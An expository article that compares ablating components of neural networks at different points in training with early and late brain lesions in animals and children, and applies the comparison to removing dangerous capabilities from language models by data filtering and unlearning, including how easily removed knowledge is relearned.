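# Removing parts of a neural network during training and after it: what each shows, and what it means for removing dangerous capabilities

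## What it means to remove a part, and when it is removed

Removing part of a neural network is a standard way to find out what that part does. Researchers can switch the part off after training, remove it during training, or train a network that never had it. These experiments often lead to different conclusions about the same part, much as the same brain injury can have different effects in infancy and adulthood.

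The timing also matters for AI safety. A developer who wants a language model to lack a dangerous capability, such as knowledge of how to make biological weapons, can keep the model from acquiring it during training or try to remove it afterward. That choice may affect whether the capability stays out, and experiments on removing parts of networks help explain why.

### How a network learns

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, or neurons. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, its weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes. The loss is a number that measures those mistakes: the further the network's outputs fall from the right answers, the higher the loss. The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. At each step the training software works out the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning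 how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Researchers choose the step size, or learning rate. They judge the finished network by its loss on examples held out of training.

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is high when it gives the actual next token a low probability. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of general text, which takes weeks or months. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a second copy of such a system to see how it turns out with a part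 missing, so such experiments tend to use small models.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both read from the stream and write to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer processes each token separately.

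Because the contributions are added together, it is easy to take one out. A layer that receives the stream *h* outputs *h* + *f*(*h*), where *f*(*h*) is what the layer adds. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removes a layer by passing *h* on unchanged. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies an attention head's output by a gate, which is 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it. Neither method changes the weights, so experimenters can restore the original network exactly. While a head is off, though, every later layer receives an altered stream, and the network loses the head's indirect influence as well as its direct one.

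Removal experiments work at many scales. A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out: a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a larger module, or a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons).

### Two uses of the word "ablation"

In surgery, ablation means the removal of tissue. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the term's use for technical systems to the computer scientist Allen Newell, who proposed removing modules from a complex program and watching how its performance changed. The word now covers two different experiments. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, switch off a component in a finished network and test what remains. Papers that propose a new architecture usually include an ablation table too, but for these the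 researchers have typically left the component out and trained again, often to show that it improves the design.

Removing a part before training and removing it afterwards can give very different results. DETR is a transformer that finds objects in images, and its encoder refines the image's features before a decoder picks out the objects. When DETR's designers removed the whole encoder before training, the network's average precision fell by 3.9 percentage points. Hütten and colleagues instead set half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention heads to zero in the trained network, and a measure of how well the network's boxes fitted the objects fell by 39 points. The two measures use different scales, so the ratio between the drops means little, but zeroing half of those weights after training appears to have done much more harm than removing the whole encoder before it.

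Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured both kinds of removal by their effect on accuracy. The networks label each position along a genome, and Tian removed the blocks that let them use information from distant positions. On simulated genomes, switching the blocks off in a trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while a network trained without them scored only 4.2 points below the full network. On real human genomes, the differences were 29.2 and 1.8 points.

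Tian traced most of the gap to normalisation layers. These rescale a network's internal numbers using averages, and when the averages cover the whole sequence, they give every position a summary of the rest. The long-range blocks contained some of these layers, so ablating the blocks also removed part of the summary, and the remaining weights could not adapt. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from its remaining normalisation layers. When Tian computed the averages separately at each position, so that they no longer carried this summary, ablation reduced performance only about 1.2 times as much as retraining without the blocks did.

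It is safest to keep the word "ablation" for switching off a component of a trained network and testing the network without further training. Training a network without the component from the start is a separate experiment.

### Four designs and two effects

In ablation, the quickest design, researchers remove a component after training and test the network immediately. This shows what this particular network relies on now, but it may understate the component's normal contribution, because the rest of the network can take over part of what the component did. This is called compensation, whether it happens immediately or through learning. Self-repair is compensation that appears within a single run of the ablated network, with no weights changed.

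Researchers can instead remove the component after training and then train the network further. This tests how much of the component's work the remaining parts can learn to do, and how quickly. Engineers often do this when they prune a network, which means permanently deleting weights or larger parts to make it smaller. Some prune during training instead.

Removing a component partway through training tests whether the timing of removal matters. Researchers may remove the component permanently, or suppress it for a while and then restore it. Suppression during training covers any experiment that inhibits a component, mechanism or capability for some or all of training while the rest of the network learns. A critical period is a stage of training when a disturbance does lasting harm that the same disturbance would not do later. Dropout, a common training technique, also intervenes during learning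 by switching off randomly chosen units at each step and restoring them afterwards.

In the remaining design, the network never has the component, so the experiment shows what learning requires. A capability seldom sits in one known part of the network, so the equivalent for a capability is data filtering, in which developers remove text on the subject from the pretraining data. The equivalent after training is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows a piece of knowledge or a capability. Both are meant to eliminate a target domain, such as medicine, while preserving a retained domain, such as the rest of biology.

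Two differences in loss, measured on the same test examples, express the contrast between ablation and training without a component:

ablation effect = loss of the trained network with the component off − loss of the same network intact

training effect = loss of a network trained without the component − loss of a network trained with it

The ablation effect and the training effect are both measured against the loss of the intact network, so subtracting the training effect from the ablation effect leaves the loss of the ablated network minus the loss of a network trained without the component. This difference is the damage that learning could have avoided. In Tian's simulated genomes, with accuracy in place of loss, it makes up about 31 of the 35 points. The difference can also be negative, at least in principle. If a component helped a network learn but was no longer used afterward, ablating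 it would do almost nothing, yet a network trained without it would perform worse.

The training effect is harder to isolate. Measuring it requires comparing two separately trained networks, so chance differences between training runs affect the result and researchers need to repeat the comparison. A network that lacks a component may also be smaller, and may do worse for that reason alone. Partly for this reason, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) separates three tests: intervening on a fixed trained network, physically deleting a module, and retraining while accounting for the network's capacity.

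### An example with two paths

A network with only two weights is enough to separate the two effects. It has parallel paths, *a* and *b*, and its output for an input *x* is (*a* + *b*)*x*. The task is to learn *y* = *x*, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 is a perfect solution. With *x* set to 1, half the squared error gives the loss:

*L* = ½(1 − *a* − *b*)²

Both weights start at 0. The slope of the loss, −(1 − *a* − *b*), is the same for each, so gradient descent changes them by equal amounts. Both end at 0.5, where the loss is 0.

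Ablating *a* reduces the output to 0.5*x* and raises the loss from 0 to ½ × 0.5², so the ablation effect is 0.125. A network that has only path *b* from the start learns *b* = 1 and also reaches a loss of 0, so the training effect of *a* is zero. The finished two-path network relies on *a*, even though a network trained without *a* can learn the task just as well.

If the ablated network is trained further, it has a head start over a new one-path network that neither effect measures. With a step size of 0.1 and only *b* able to change, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after *n* steps the error is 0.9ⁿ times what it was. The ablated network starts with an error of 0.5 and gets down to 0.05 in 22 steps, while the new network starts with an error of 1 and needs 29. The ablated network needs seven fewer steps because ablation deleted *a* but left *b* holding half of the solution.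 Removing *a* after only three steps of joint training leaves *b* holding much less of the solution.

| Network | Error when the count begins | Steps until the error is 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|
| New, with *b* alone | 1 | 29 |
| *a* removed after three steps of training | 0.756 | 26 |
| *a* removed after full training | 0.5 | 22 |

The two paths end up with equal weights only because they start with equal weights. If *a* begins at 0.2 and *b* at 0, gradient descent preserves the difference, and the weights finish at 0.6 and 0.4. Ablating *a* then raises the loss by 0.18 and ablating *b* raises it by 0.08, although the training effect is still zero for both. The starting weights therefore change the ablation results even though the task is the same.

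When each path has several layers, such accidents can grow. The slope for a weight then depends on the other weights in its path, so the stronger path learns faster and may end up producing nearly all of the output. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes this "winner-takes-all" pattern and how large steps of gradient descent can push the paths back towards equal contributions. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) used a multilayer version of the two-path network to study temporary removal. When one path was blocked early in training, the other learned everything, while a block late in training changed almost nothing.

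### Relearning cost

The head start matters in practice because someone who has a model's weights can keep training it. If a little fine-tuning is enough to bring the model back to an untreated model's performance in the target domain, anyone with the weights and some suitable text can undo the removal.

Researchers count the training steps, tokens or computing power needed to relearn what was removed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small language models and then fine-tuned them on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until a model's loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. After unlearning, this took 50 steps, or about 13 million tokens of biology. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used the same criterion for medical text, and for each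 model they picked the learning rate that met it in the fewest steps. This matters because a badly tuned attempt at relearning makes any removal look more durable than it is.

Whether fifty steps is many or few depends on how many a model that never saw the target data would need. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) already defines successful unlearning as making the treated model behave much like one retrained from scratch without that data. But similar behaviour at the time of the test is not enough. In the same work, unlearned models tended to recover the forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not contain it, which a retrained model ideally would not do. In the two-path network, the corresponding comparison is 22 steps against 29.

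Earlier learning does not always make relearning faster, however. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, fine-tuned it on a version with some rules deleted, and then trained it on the full grammar again. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the network took to recover the deleted rules. At the bottom level, recovery took longer than learning the same rules from random weights, because training first had to undo fine-tuning's suppression of those rules.

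## Brain injuries early and late in life

Neuroscientists have compared early and late damage to the same part of the brain since the late 1930s, when the neurologist Margaret Kennard began studying infant monkeys with injuries to the motor cortex, which directs movement. The infants seemed to fare better than adult monkeys with the same injuries (Kolb, 2024, *Patricia Goldman-Rakic*). The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber later named the idea that an early brain injury is better than a late one the Kennard principle.

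Kennard's own results were more complicated than the rule that earlier injuries do less harm. Fitch, Alexander and Threlkeld (2013), in *Early neural disruption and auditory processing outcomes in rodent models*, point out that early injuries tended to do more harm in regions already close to maturity, and that some monkeys that moved well at first developed problems as they grew. Kennard never directly endorsed the rule, which spread after her death. Fitch and colleagues' own work on hearing in rats casts doubt on any such simple rule. Small injuries to both sides of the cortex did more harm while young neurons were still migrating than after they had arrived. But when one side of the brain lost blood flow and oxygen, rats injured at a stage comparable to premature birth had no detectable problem by adulthood, while rats injured at a stage comparable to full-term birth had lasting problems.

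### Deficits that appear with age

The best-known exceptions to the principle come from studies of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that used a memory test called the delayed-response task. An experimenter lets a monkey see where a reward is, hides the scene behind an opaque screen for a few seconds, and then lets the monkey choose between two or more places. The reward's location changes from trial to trial, so the monkey has to remember where it just saw the reward. Adult monkeys do badly at this after losing the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. But monkeys that had lost it at five days old learned the task as well as uninjured monkeys, as the Kennard principle would predict.

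Patricia Goldman-Rakic repeatedly tested monkeys with early brain injuries as they grew up. Four monkeys with early dorsolateral lesions did as well as uninjured monkeys at 12 months. At 24 months two of them had large deficits, and at 28 months all four did very badly.

Goldman-Rakic's explanation was that a young monkey can solve the task using regions that mature sooner than the dorsolateral cortex, such as the caudate nucleus deep in the brain. The dorsolateral cortex normally takes over as it matures, so losing it impairs the monkey only from then on. On this account, the injured monkeys had not recovered a lost ability at 12 months, because even uninjured monkeys would not yet have relied on that area. Temporarily silencing the prefrontal cortex of developing monkeys by cooling it gave a similar result. So did lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex, a neighbouring area that matures earlier.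 Monkeys that lost it in infancy matched uninjured monkeys at 2.5 months but did worse on the same tasks by one year.

Monkeys that lost the dorsolateral area before birth, however, did not develop the deficit, and Goldman-Rakic found anatomical changes in their brains that may have compensated. The evidence is thin, because the comparison that Kolb reproduces has only one such animal, operated on at 106 days of gestation. But cats and rats, which are born at an earlier stage of brain development, also keep more function after frontal lesions in infancy, and in those species this sparing is accompanied by physical remodelling of the brain.

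Early damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that supports memory, can also cause problems that appear only later, as it does in the prefrontal cortex. *Role of the Primate Perirhinal Cortex in Memory and Emotional Regulation* (Bachevalier and Weiss, 2026) describes monkeys whose hippocampus researchers had damaged at 10 to 12 days old. To test recognition, the researchers showed a monkey an object, waited, and then showed it that object beside a new one. A monkey that remembers the old object spends longer looking at the new one. At 1.5 and 6 months, the injured monkeys did as well as uninjured ones. At 18 months, they forgot objects after the longest delay, two minutes, and the problem lasted into adulthood. The hippocampus keeps developing until a monkey is at least one to two years old, which fits Goldman-Rakic's explanation.

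Bevandić, Chareyron and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic memory development*, equate a month of a young monkey's life with about four months of a child's, so an 18-month-old monkey corresponds to a child of about six. Loss of oxygen at birth can damage a child's hippocampus, and there too researchers have noted memory problems only from school age. *Attentional Measures of Memory in Typically Developing and Hypoxic–Ischemic Injured Infants* suggests that the problems may emerge late because the hippocampus matures late, or may be present all along but go unnoticed until school makes demands on memory. The monkey results favour late emergence, at least in monkeys, because the animals took the same kind of test at every age.

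Early damage can also do harm that adult damage does not. The perirhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, helps an animal judge whether an object is familiar. Monkeys that lost it shortly after birth had milder recognition problems than monkeys that lost it as adults, which suggests that other regions partly compensated. But as adults, the early-injured monkeys struggled whenever a task's rule changed and they had to attend to a different feature of the objects. In preliminary results, monkeys whose whole medial temporal lobe, including the perirhinal cortex, was damaged in adulthood had little trouble of this kind. Bachevalier and Weiss suggest that the prefrontal cortex needs input from the perirhinal cortex while it is developing. If so, the perirhinal cortex matters more while flexible control is developing than afterward.

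The early lesions slowed learning as well. In *Neonatal Perirhinal Lesions in Rhesus Macaques Alter Performance on Working Memory Tasks*, monkeys had to keep track of which objects they had already picked. Those with early perirhinal lesions took an average of 43 sessions to reach the required standard, those with early hippocampal lesions took 44, and uninjured monkeys took 13. A researcher who checked only whether the monkeys could reach the standard would have missed this difference.

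### Language after an early stroke

In people, the usual example of the Kennard principle is language, which in most adults depends mainly on the left hemisphere. About 30% of adults who have a stroke develop aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language, and fewer than 24% of those recover fully within 18 months (Heimgärtner, Gschaidmeier and colleagues, 2024, *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language*). Yet many children who have a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth develop language in the normal range.

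Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, scanned the brains of 13 people who had had such strokes and 11 healthy siblings from the same families. In one task they heard short descriptions of everyday things and pressed a button if the description was correct. The stroke group got 95.2% right and the siblings 97.5%. In another they judged whether a speaker sounded happy, sad or angry, and the stroke group got 92.3% right and the siblings 92.6%. The stroke group processed sentences in regions of the right hemisphere that mirror the usual language regions on the left. After a left-hemisphere stroke in adulthood, the right hemisphere can restore language only to a limited extent.

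The stroke group may still have lost some ability despite these scores. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were easy enough for almost everyone to do well. Also, none of the participants had chronic epilepsy, which accounts for much of the language difficulty that follows early strokes.

Heimgärtner and colleagues found less encouraging results using standard tests of vocabulary and verbal ability. They compared people who had a stroke in childhood, between the ages of two months and 16 years, with people who had one around birth and people who never had one. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average of the whole sample, adjusted for non-verbal intelligence. The lateralisation index is positive when language activity is mainly on the left side of the brain.

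| Group | People | Mean language score | Mean lateralisation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke in childhood | 9 | −0.30 | 0.79 |
| Stroke around birth | 23 | −0.38 | 0.13 |
| No stroke | 33 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Both stroke groups scored about equally, and well below the people without strokes, although the groups differed in where the brain processed language. Everyone in the childhood group with a readable scan still processed language mainly on the left, but about half of the people with left-sided strokes around birth did not. Four of the nine people in the childhood group had aphasia at first and all four recovered from it, so a doctor could easily overlook their remaining difficulties.

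Leaving out the people with epilepsy, all of whom were in the birth group, did not close the gap. But nine people are too few to settle whether age at injury or the side of the stroke matters. Also, most of the birth group had venous strokes deep in the brain, whereas Martin and colleagues studied large arterial strokes in the cortex. The two sets of results are compatible, since the right hemisphere may take on sentence processing well enough for simple tasks and still leave a person's overall command of language somewhat weaker.

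### Whether the right hemisphere gains a new function

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, deny that the right hemisphere takes on a new function in these cases. In their view, brain tissue reorganises only if it receives a new kind of input and performs a new computation, and both matter for behaviour. They argue that the right hemisphere can already process language. Scans of healthy people show activity there during language tasks, though less than on the left, and some people without brain damage process language on both sides or mainly on the right. Right-sided strokes around birth also impair language development, which suggests that the right hemisphere normally contributes. If so, an early stroke on the left would strengthen a capacity that the right hemisphere had from the start.

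They find the same process in mice. Each of a mouse's whiskers sends signals to its own small patch of cortex. When researchers destroyed one patch, some neurons in the neighbouring patches came to respond more strongly to that patch's whisker, but only after the researchers had plucked all the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on it. These neurons had not switched over to the whisker, since they had responded to it before the injury.

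An experiment on newborn ferrets is harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed patches of neurons tuned to the orientation of what the ferret saw, as visual cortex does. The ferrets could use this cortex to detect light, and they lost that ability when the researchers destroyed the cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that the ferrets only had to detect a signal, which auditory cortex does anyway. This is a fair reply about the experiment, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, because almost any successful takeover can be redescribed as a general ability applied to new input.

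Some evidence against this view comes from the anatomical changes in monkeys operated on before birth, which suggest that a very young brain can do more than strengthen what it has. Martin and colleagues also found that sentence processing and the processing of emotional tone, which healthy people carry out mainly on the right, overlapped less in the stroke group than a simple mirror image of the left hemisphere would predict. The two functions occupied neighbouring but largely separate areas. This could mean that the layout of the right hemisphere had changed, but the researchers could not tell how it had looked in infancy, and they too think the right hemisphere may start out with some potential for language.

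An existing capacity in the right hemisphere does not explain why age matters, because adults have a right hemisphere too and recover much less. Makin and Krakauer leave open whether this is because a critical period has ended or because the language regions of the two adult hemispheres are connected differently. Martin and colleagues suggest that systems compete, so that whichever handles a kind of input slightly better becomes more likely to handle it next time, while the other becomes less likely to and specialises in something else. This resembles the "winner-takes-all" learning of parallel paths in a deep linear network, and it would make the losing system less and less able to take over.

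### Time since the injury

Comparisons of infants with adults often vary both the age at injury and the time since injury. A child who had a stroke at birth and takes a language test at 12 has had twelve years to adapt, while the recovery rate for adult aphasia covers only 18 months. Some of the children's apparent advantage may therefore come from having had more time to recover.

Adult animals can recover surprisingly well given enough time. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muted some of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a brain region that zebra finches need in order to sing. Ten days after the treatment, the adult birds' song did not resemble the original. Its structure began to return after 40 to 50 days, and by about day 70 the song closely matched the original, although activity in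 HVC was still well below normal. If the researchers had stopped after a month, they could easily have concluded that the birds had lost their song permanently.

### Sudden silencing and permanent loss

Over shorter periods, the time since an injury can also change the conclusion about what a brain area does. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that lose their motor cortex after learning this can still do it when tested five to ten days later. But when the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats performed very poorly, even though the drug reached much less tissue than the lesions had destroyed. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these five rats, and ten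 days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before.

The same thing happened in zebra finches. Their song region HVC receives input from another region, Nif. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the birds' songs became something like the babbling of young finches. Five other birds lost Nif permanently, and when they began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

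To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the operation succeeded, activity in HVC dropped at once and then recovered. Most of the recovery in resting activity came within hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds were reliably singing their old song again. HVC's activity during song changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

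The finches with lesions on both sides had not sung before their songs returned, so practice cannot explain the recovery. Otchy and colleagues propose that neurons in HVC adjusted to the missing input by becoming easier to excite. They modelled HVC as a chain of groups of neurons, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons in the model did not reach their firing threshold, and activity often died out before the end of the song. Once each neuron could lower its threshold to restore its usual level of activity, the chain ran to the end again. Nif had helped keep HVC excitable but did not store the song.

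The effect may depend on how experimenters disrupt Nif. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond flashes of light aimed at the ends of Nif's fibres in HVC left the songs of four birds unchanged. This disturbance was briefer and more limited than silencing the whole of Nif, so the finding does not contradict the earlier result.

*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes a similar puzzle in eye movements. Two areas of a monkey's brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, each connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. Permanently removing either one causes only temporary deficits, while removing both causes lasting ones, which suggests that the two routes are independent. But when researchers numbed the superior colliculus and electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, they produced an eye movement only about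 half the time, and the eyes landed in unusually variable places. If the routes were independent, the stimulation should have worked normally.

Such a conflict could arise because the silenced area normally produces the behaviour, and another area can take over after a permanent loss but needs time to do so. It could also arise because other areas produce the behaviour, and the sudden loss of input disrupts them until they readjust. Bell and Bultitude take the eye-movement results to mean that the surviving route takes over after a delay, while the recordings from HVC support the second explanation for finch song. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, because in both cases the animal does badly at first and recovers later. For this reason, Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, warn against treating recovery from a lesion as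 proof that the lost area had only a supporting role.

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, devised a test that can separate the two. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex, in three stages:

1. They silenced it on a third of the trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials.
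2. They silenced it for whole sessions, six days in a row. By the first full day, most of the mice's ability had returned.
3. They went back to silencing it on a third of the trials, and the deficit returned.

The mice failed again when the visual cortex was occasionally silenced in the third stage, so they had probably gone back to relying on it as soon as it was available. If other areas had only needed to get used to working without its input, they should have coped. The adjustment doesn't seem to have worn off between sessions, because the mice did not begin each session of the second stage badly. However, the silencing was incomplete. In recordings, continuous light reduced the firing of neurons in the visual cortex by 76%. Slonina and colleagues warn that, in general, other areas may treat such remaining activity as usable input.

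A lesion may also prompt recovery that silencing does not. In an experiment that Quintana and colleagues cite, mice trained to tell tones apart regained that ability within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not when researchers kept the cortex silent for the same length of time.

### Missing genes and suppressed genes

Geneticists have found a similar discrepancy. A knockout disables a gene by mutation, while a knockdown usually leaves the gene in place and reduces the amount of its product. In zebrafish, knocking down the gene *egfl7* causes severe blood vessel defects, yet most fish with a mutated *egfl7* look normal. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, report that the mutants make more of certain related proteins, which probably compensate for the missing one. The knockdown chemical did little or no harm to fish that already had the mutation, so its toxicity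 cannot explain the defects in normal fish.

The timing of a loss matters for genes too. The gene *Rb1* helps stop cells from dividing. When researchers deleted it in mouse cells that had already stopped, the cells could start dividing again. Cells from mice that had never had a working copy of the gene stayed at rest, partly because they made more of a related protein.

Some of this compensation seems to be a response to the mutation itself rather than to the loss of the protein. When researchers restored the actin protein that mutant mouse cells lacked, the cells kept overproducing a related one. Artificial networks have no counterpart to this, because a network learns to compensate for a missing part only if the loss of that part increases its error on the training data.

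### What to separate in experiments on networks

Ablation is closest to sudden silencing, except that an ablated network doesn't readjust afterwards, as a finch's HVC does over two days. Ablation therefore shows a dependence that has already formed, and some of the damage may come from disrupting other parts that perform the task themselves, as happened in Tian's genome networks.

When ablation does no harm, the network may have spare capacity. The eye-movement studies suggest checking this by removing two parts separately and then together. If only the joint removal does lasting damage, each part can compensate for the loss of the other. The same check is useful for language models that show self-repair.

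The time needed to relearn is separate from the level finally reached. The monkeys with early hippocampal lesions reached the same standard as uninjured monkeys but needed more than three times as many sessions. For a developer who wants to keep a dangerous capability out of a model, the extra training needed to relearn it may be most of the protection. But the finches recovered their song without practising it, so a capability that returns quickly may have been there all along. The same may be true of unlearned language models whose forgotten content comes back after fine-tuning on harmless text.

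Goldman-Rakic's experiments on monkeys also show the risk of testing only once. Artificial networks have critical periods too. A network that lacks a part may keep up with an intact one early in training and fall behind later, once the intact network begins to use that part. Researchers who compare the two only at an early checkpoint could wrongly conclude that the part does nothing.

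## Disturbing a network at chosen moments of training

People who suffer brain injuries in infancy differ from those who suffer them in adulthood in many ways besides their age at injury. With an artificial network, an experimenter can start from the same weights each time, do the same damage at different points in training, and compare the results. In the early 1990s, psychologists damaged small networks during training to find out how language disorders arise. Later experimenters disturbed the training data or switched off parts of a network at set times.

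### The same damage before and after learning

An adult with brain damage may still produce *walked* but no longer produce *went*. One explanation is that the brain has separate parts for the rule and for the exceptions, and that the damage destroyed only the part for exceptions. Some psychologists explain similar patterns in children by proposing that one part failed to develop while the rest developed normally. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, called the assumption that the rest develops normally "Residual Normality" and tested it on networks.

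Their first network learned the past tenses of 500 invented verbs, of which 410 were regular and 90 were exceptions modelled on pairs such as *hit*/*hit*, *hide*/*hid* and *go*/*went*. The network had a layer of 50 hidden units between its input and output. Without damage, it learned every verb and applied the rule correctly to 77% of new verbs. The researchers then damaged networks in the same ways either before or after training, and did not retrain those damaged after it.

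| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting connections until about 90% of regular verbs were right | 80% of connections | 2.5% of connections |
| Adding random noise to the hidden units | No learning once the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 | Some correct answers even at 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply to their input | Little effect | Exceptions fell from 100% to 30% correct, regular verbs only slightly |

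Deleting connections from a trained network destroys what they have stored, while an untrained network loses only capacity and can learn the task with the connections that remain. Noise did more harm early, because a network that is noisy from the start never receives a reliable signal to learn from, whereas a trained network can tolerate a good deal of noise. Early damage is therefore not always milder than late damage, since learning can make up for it only if the network has enough capacity left and a usable signal.

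The trained network had no chance to recover, so the gap between 80% and 2.5% does not show that it had lost the ability to. Chang and Lambon Ralph (2020), in *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production*, did retrain a network after damaging it. Their network repeated words using two parallel pathways, and it learned the task about equally well however they divided the hidden units between them. Recovery depended on how much capacity survived. The larger pathway could take over when the smaller one was damaged, but damage to the larger pathway left a lasting impairment.

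The pattern of errors also depends on what the network is learning. In 1993 Marchman damaged networks before and during their training on the past tense. When the vocabulary contained only regular verbs, the damage did no lasting harm. When it mixed regular and irregular verbs, the regular verbs became more vulnerable to damage as training went on, while the network learned the irregular ones quickly and damage affected them little. Marchman concluded that a critical period can result from what a network has already learned, without a biological timetable. But Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith found that damage hurt irregular verbs more than regular ones, so neither study supports a general rule about which kind is more fragile.

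Guest, Caso and Cooper found a similar reversal in a model of word meaning (*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, 2020). Cutting connections impaired the naming of animals and manufactured objects alike when the model had been trained on one set of examples, but impaired the naming of manufactured objects more when it had been trained on another. The effect of a lesion therefore reflects the training examples as well as the network.

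Even opposite patterns of impairment do not prove that a network has separate parts. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan reused the first network and the verbs of Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith. When they deleted 80% of the connections before training, the network learned 75% of the regular verbs and 22% of the exceptions. When they instead kept all the connections but hid the regular ending 60% of the time, as if a child had failed to hear it, the network learned 38% of the regular verbs and 97% of the exceptions. The same undivided network produced both patterns, though a neuropsychologist who saw them might infer one system for rules and another for exceptions.

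### When one route is missing from the start

To test Residual Normality directly, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith built a network with two routes from input to output, a direct one and an indirect one through 20 hidden units. The direct route learned faster and suited regular verbs, while the indirect route was better at exceptions. In an undamaged network, the routes came to specialise only partly.

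When the researchers damaged one route before training, the other took over some of its work, and the network did worse on every kind of verb. The intact route did not develop as it would have in an undamaged network, so Residual Normality did not hold. Both routes learn from the same error, so each learns from whatever error the other fails to remove.

Early damage also left a weakness that might not show in the final scores. Deleting half the weights of one route after training reduced performance more in networks with early damage than in networks without it, even when the damaged networks had reached reasonable scores beforehand. A network can thus compensate well for a missing part and still be less able to withstand further damage.

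Compensation has limits. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe a network in which one route carries information about what an object is and another about where it is. Neither route receives the information it would need to replace the other, so the surviving route should develop normally. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) objects more broadly that no developmental disorder provides evidence for the altered organisation seen in these simulations, and that the evidence from children supports Residual Normality. That objection concerns children, and the simulation is still enough to show that removing one route changes the other in networks whose routes overlap in what they can learn.

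*Computational Modeling of Interventions for Developmental Disorders* (Thomas, Fedor and colleagues, 2019) reviewed attempts to simulate treatment. These had not yet shown a way for treatment to make a network start using a compensating mechanism that it had not already engaged.

### Blurred images at the start of training

Interest in critical periods revived with larger networks. Covering a kitten's eye can permanently impair that eye's vision, but only if it is done early in life. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for the same effect in a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. They first trained it on blurred images, made by shrinking each photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After a number of epochs, or passes through the training images, they switched to the clean versions and trained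 for another 160 epochs. For comparison, they trained another network on only the clean images for 160 epochs.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate, making up to three times as many errors as the undisturbed one. To test the effect of timing alone, the researchers also blurred the images for a fixed 40 epochs, starting at different points. The harm was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly. Blurring late in training had little or no effect.

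Other disturbances did not follow this pattern. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels for the first part of training did no lasting harm. Replacing every image with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Blurring did more damage because it taught the network a useful but incomplete way to classify photographs without using fine detail.

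Achille and colleagues explained the effect using Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the network's outputs. They computed the slope of the log-probability of an answer with respect to each weight, squared the slopes, added them up, and averaged the total over the images and over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. In an undisturbed network, this number rose steeply at first and then fell, although accuracy kept improving. The network was most sensitive to blur around the time this number was high.

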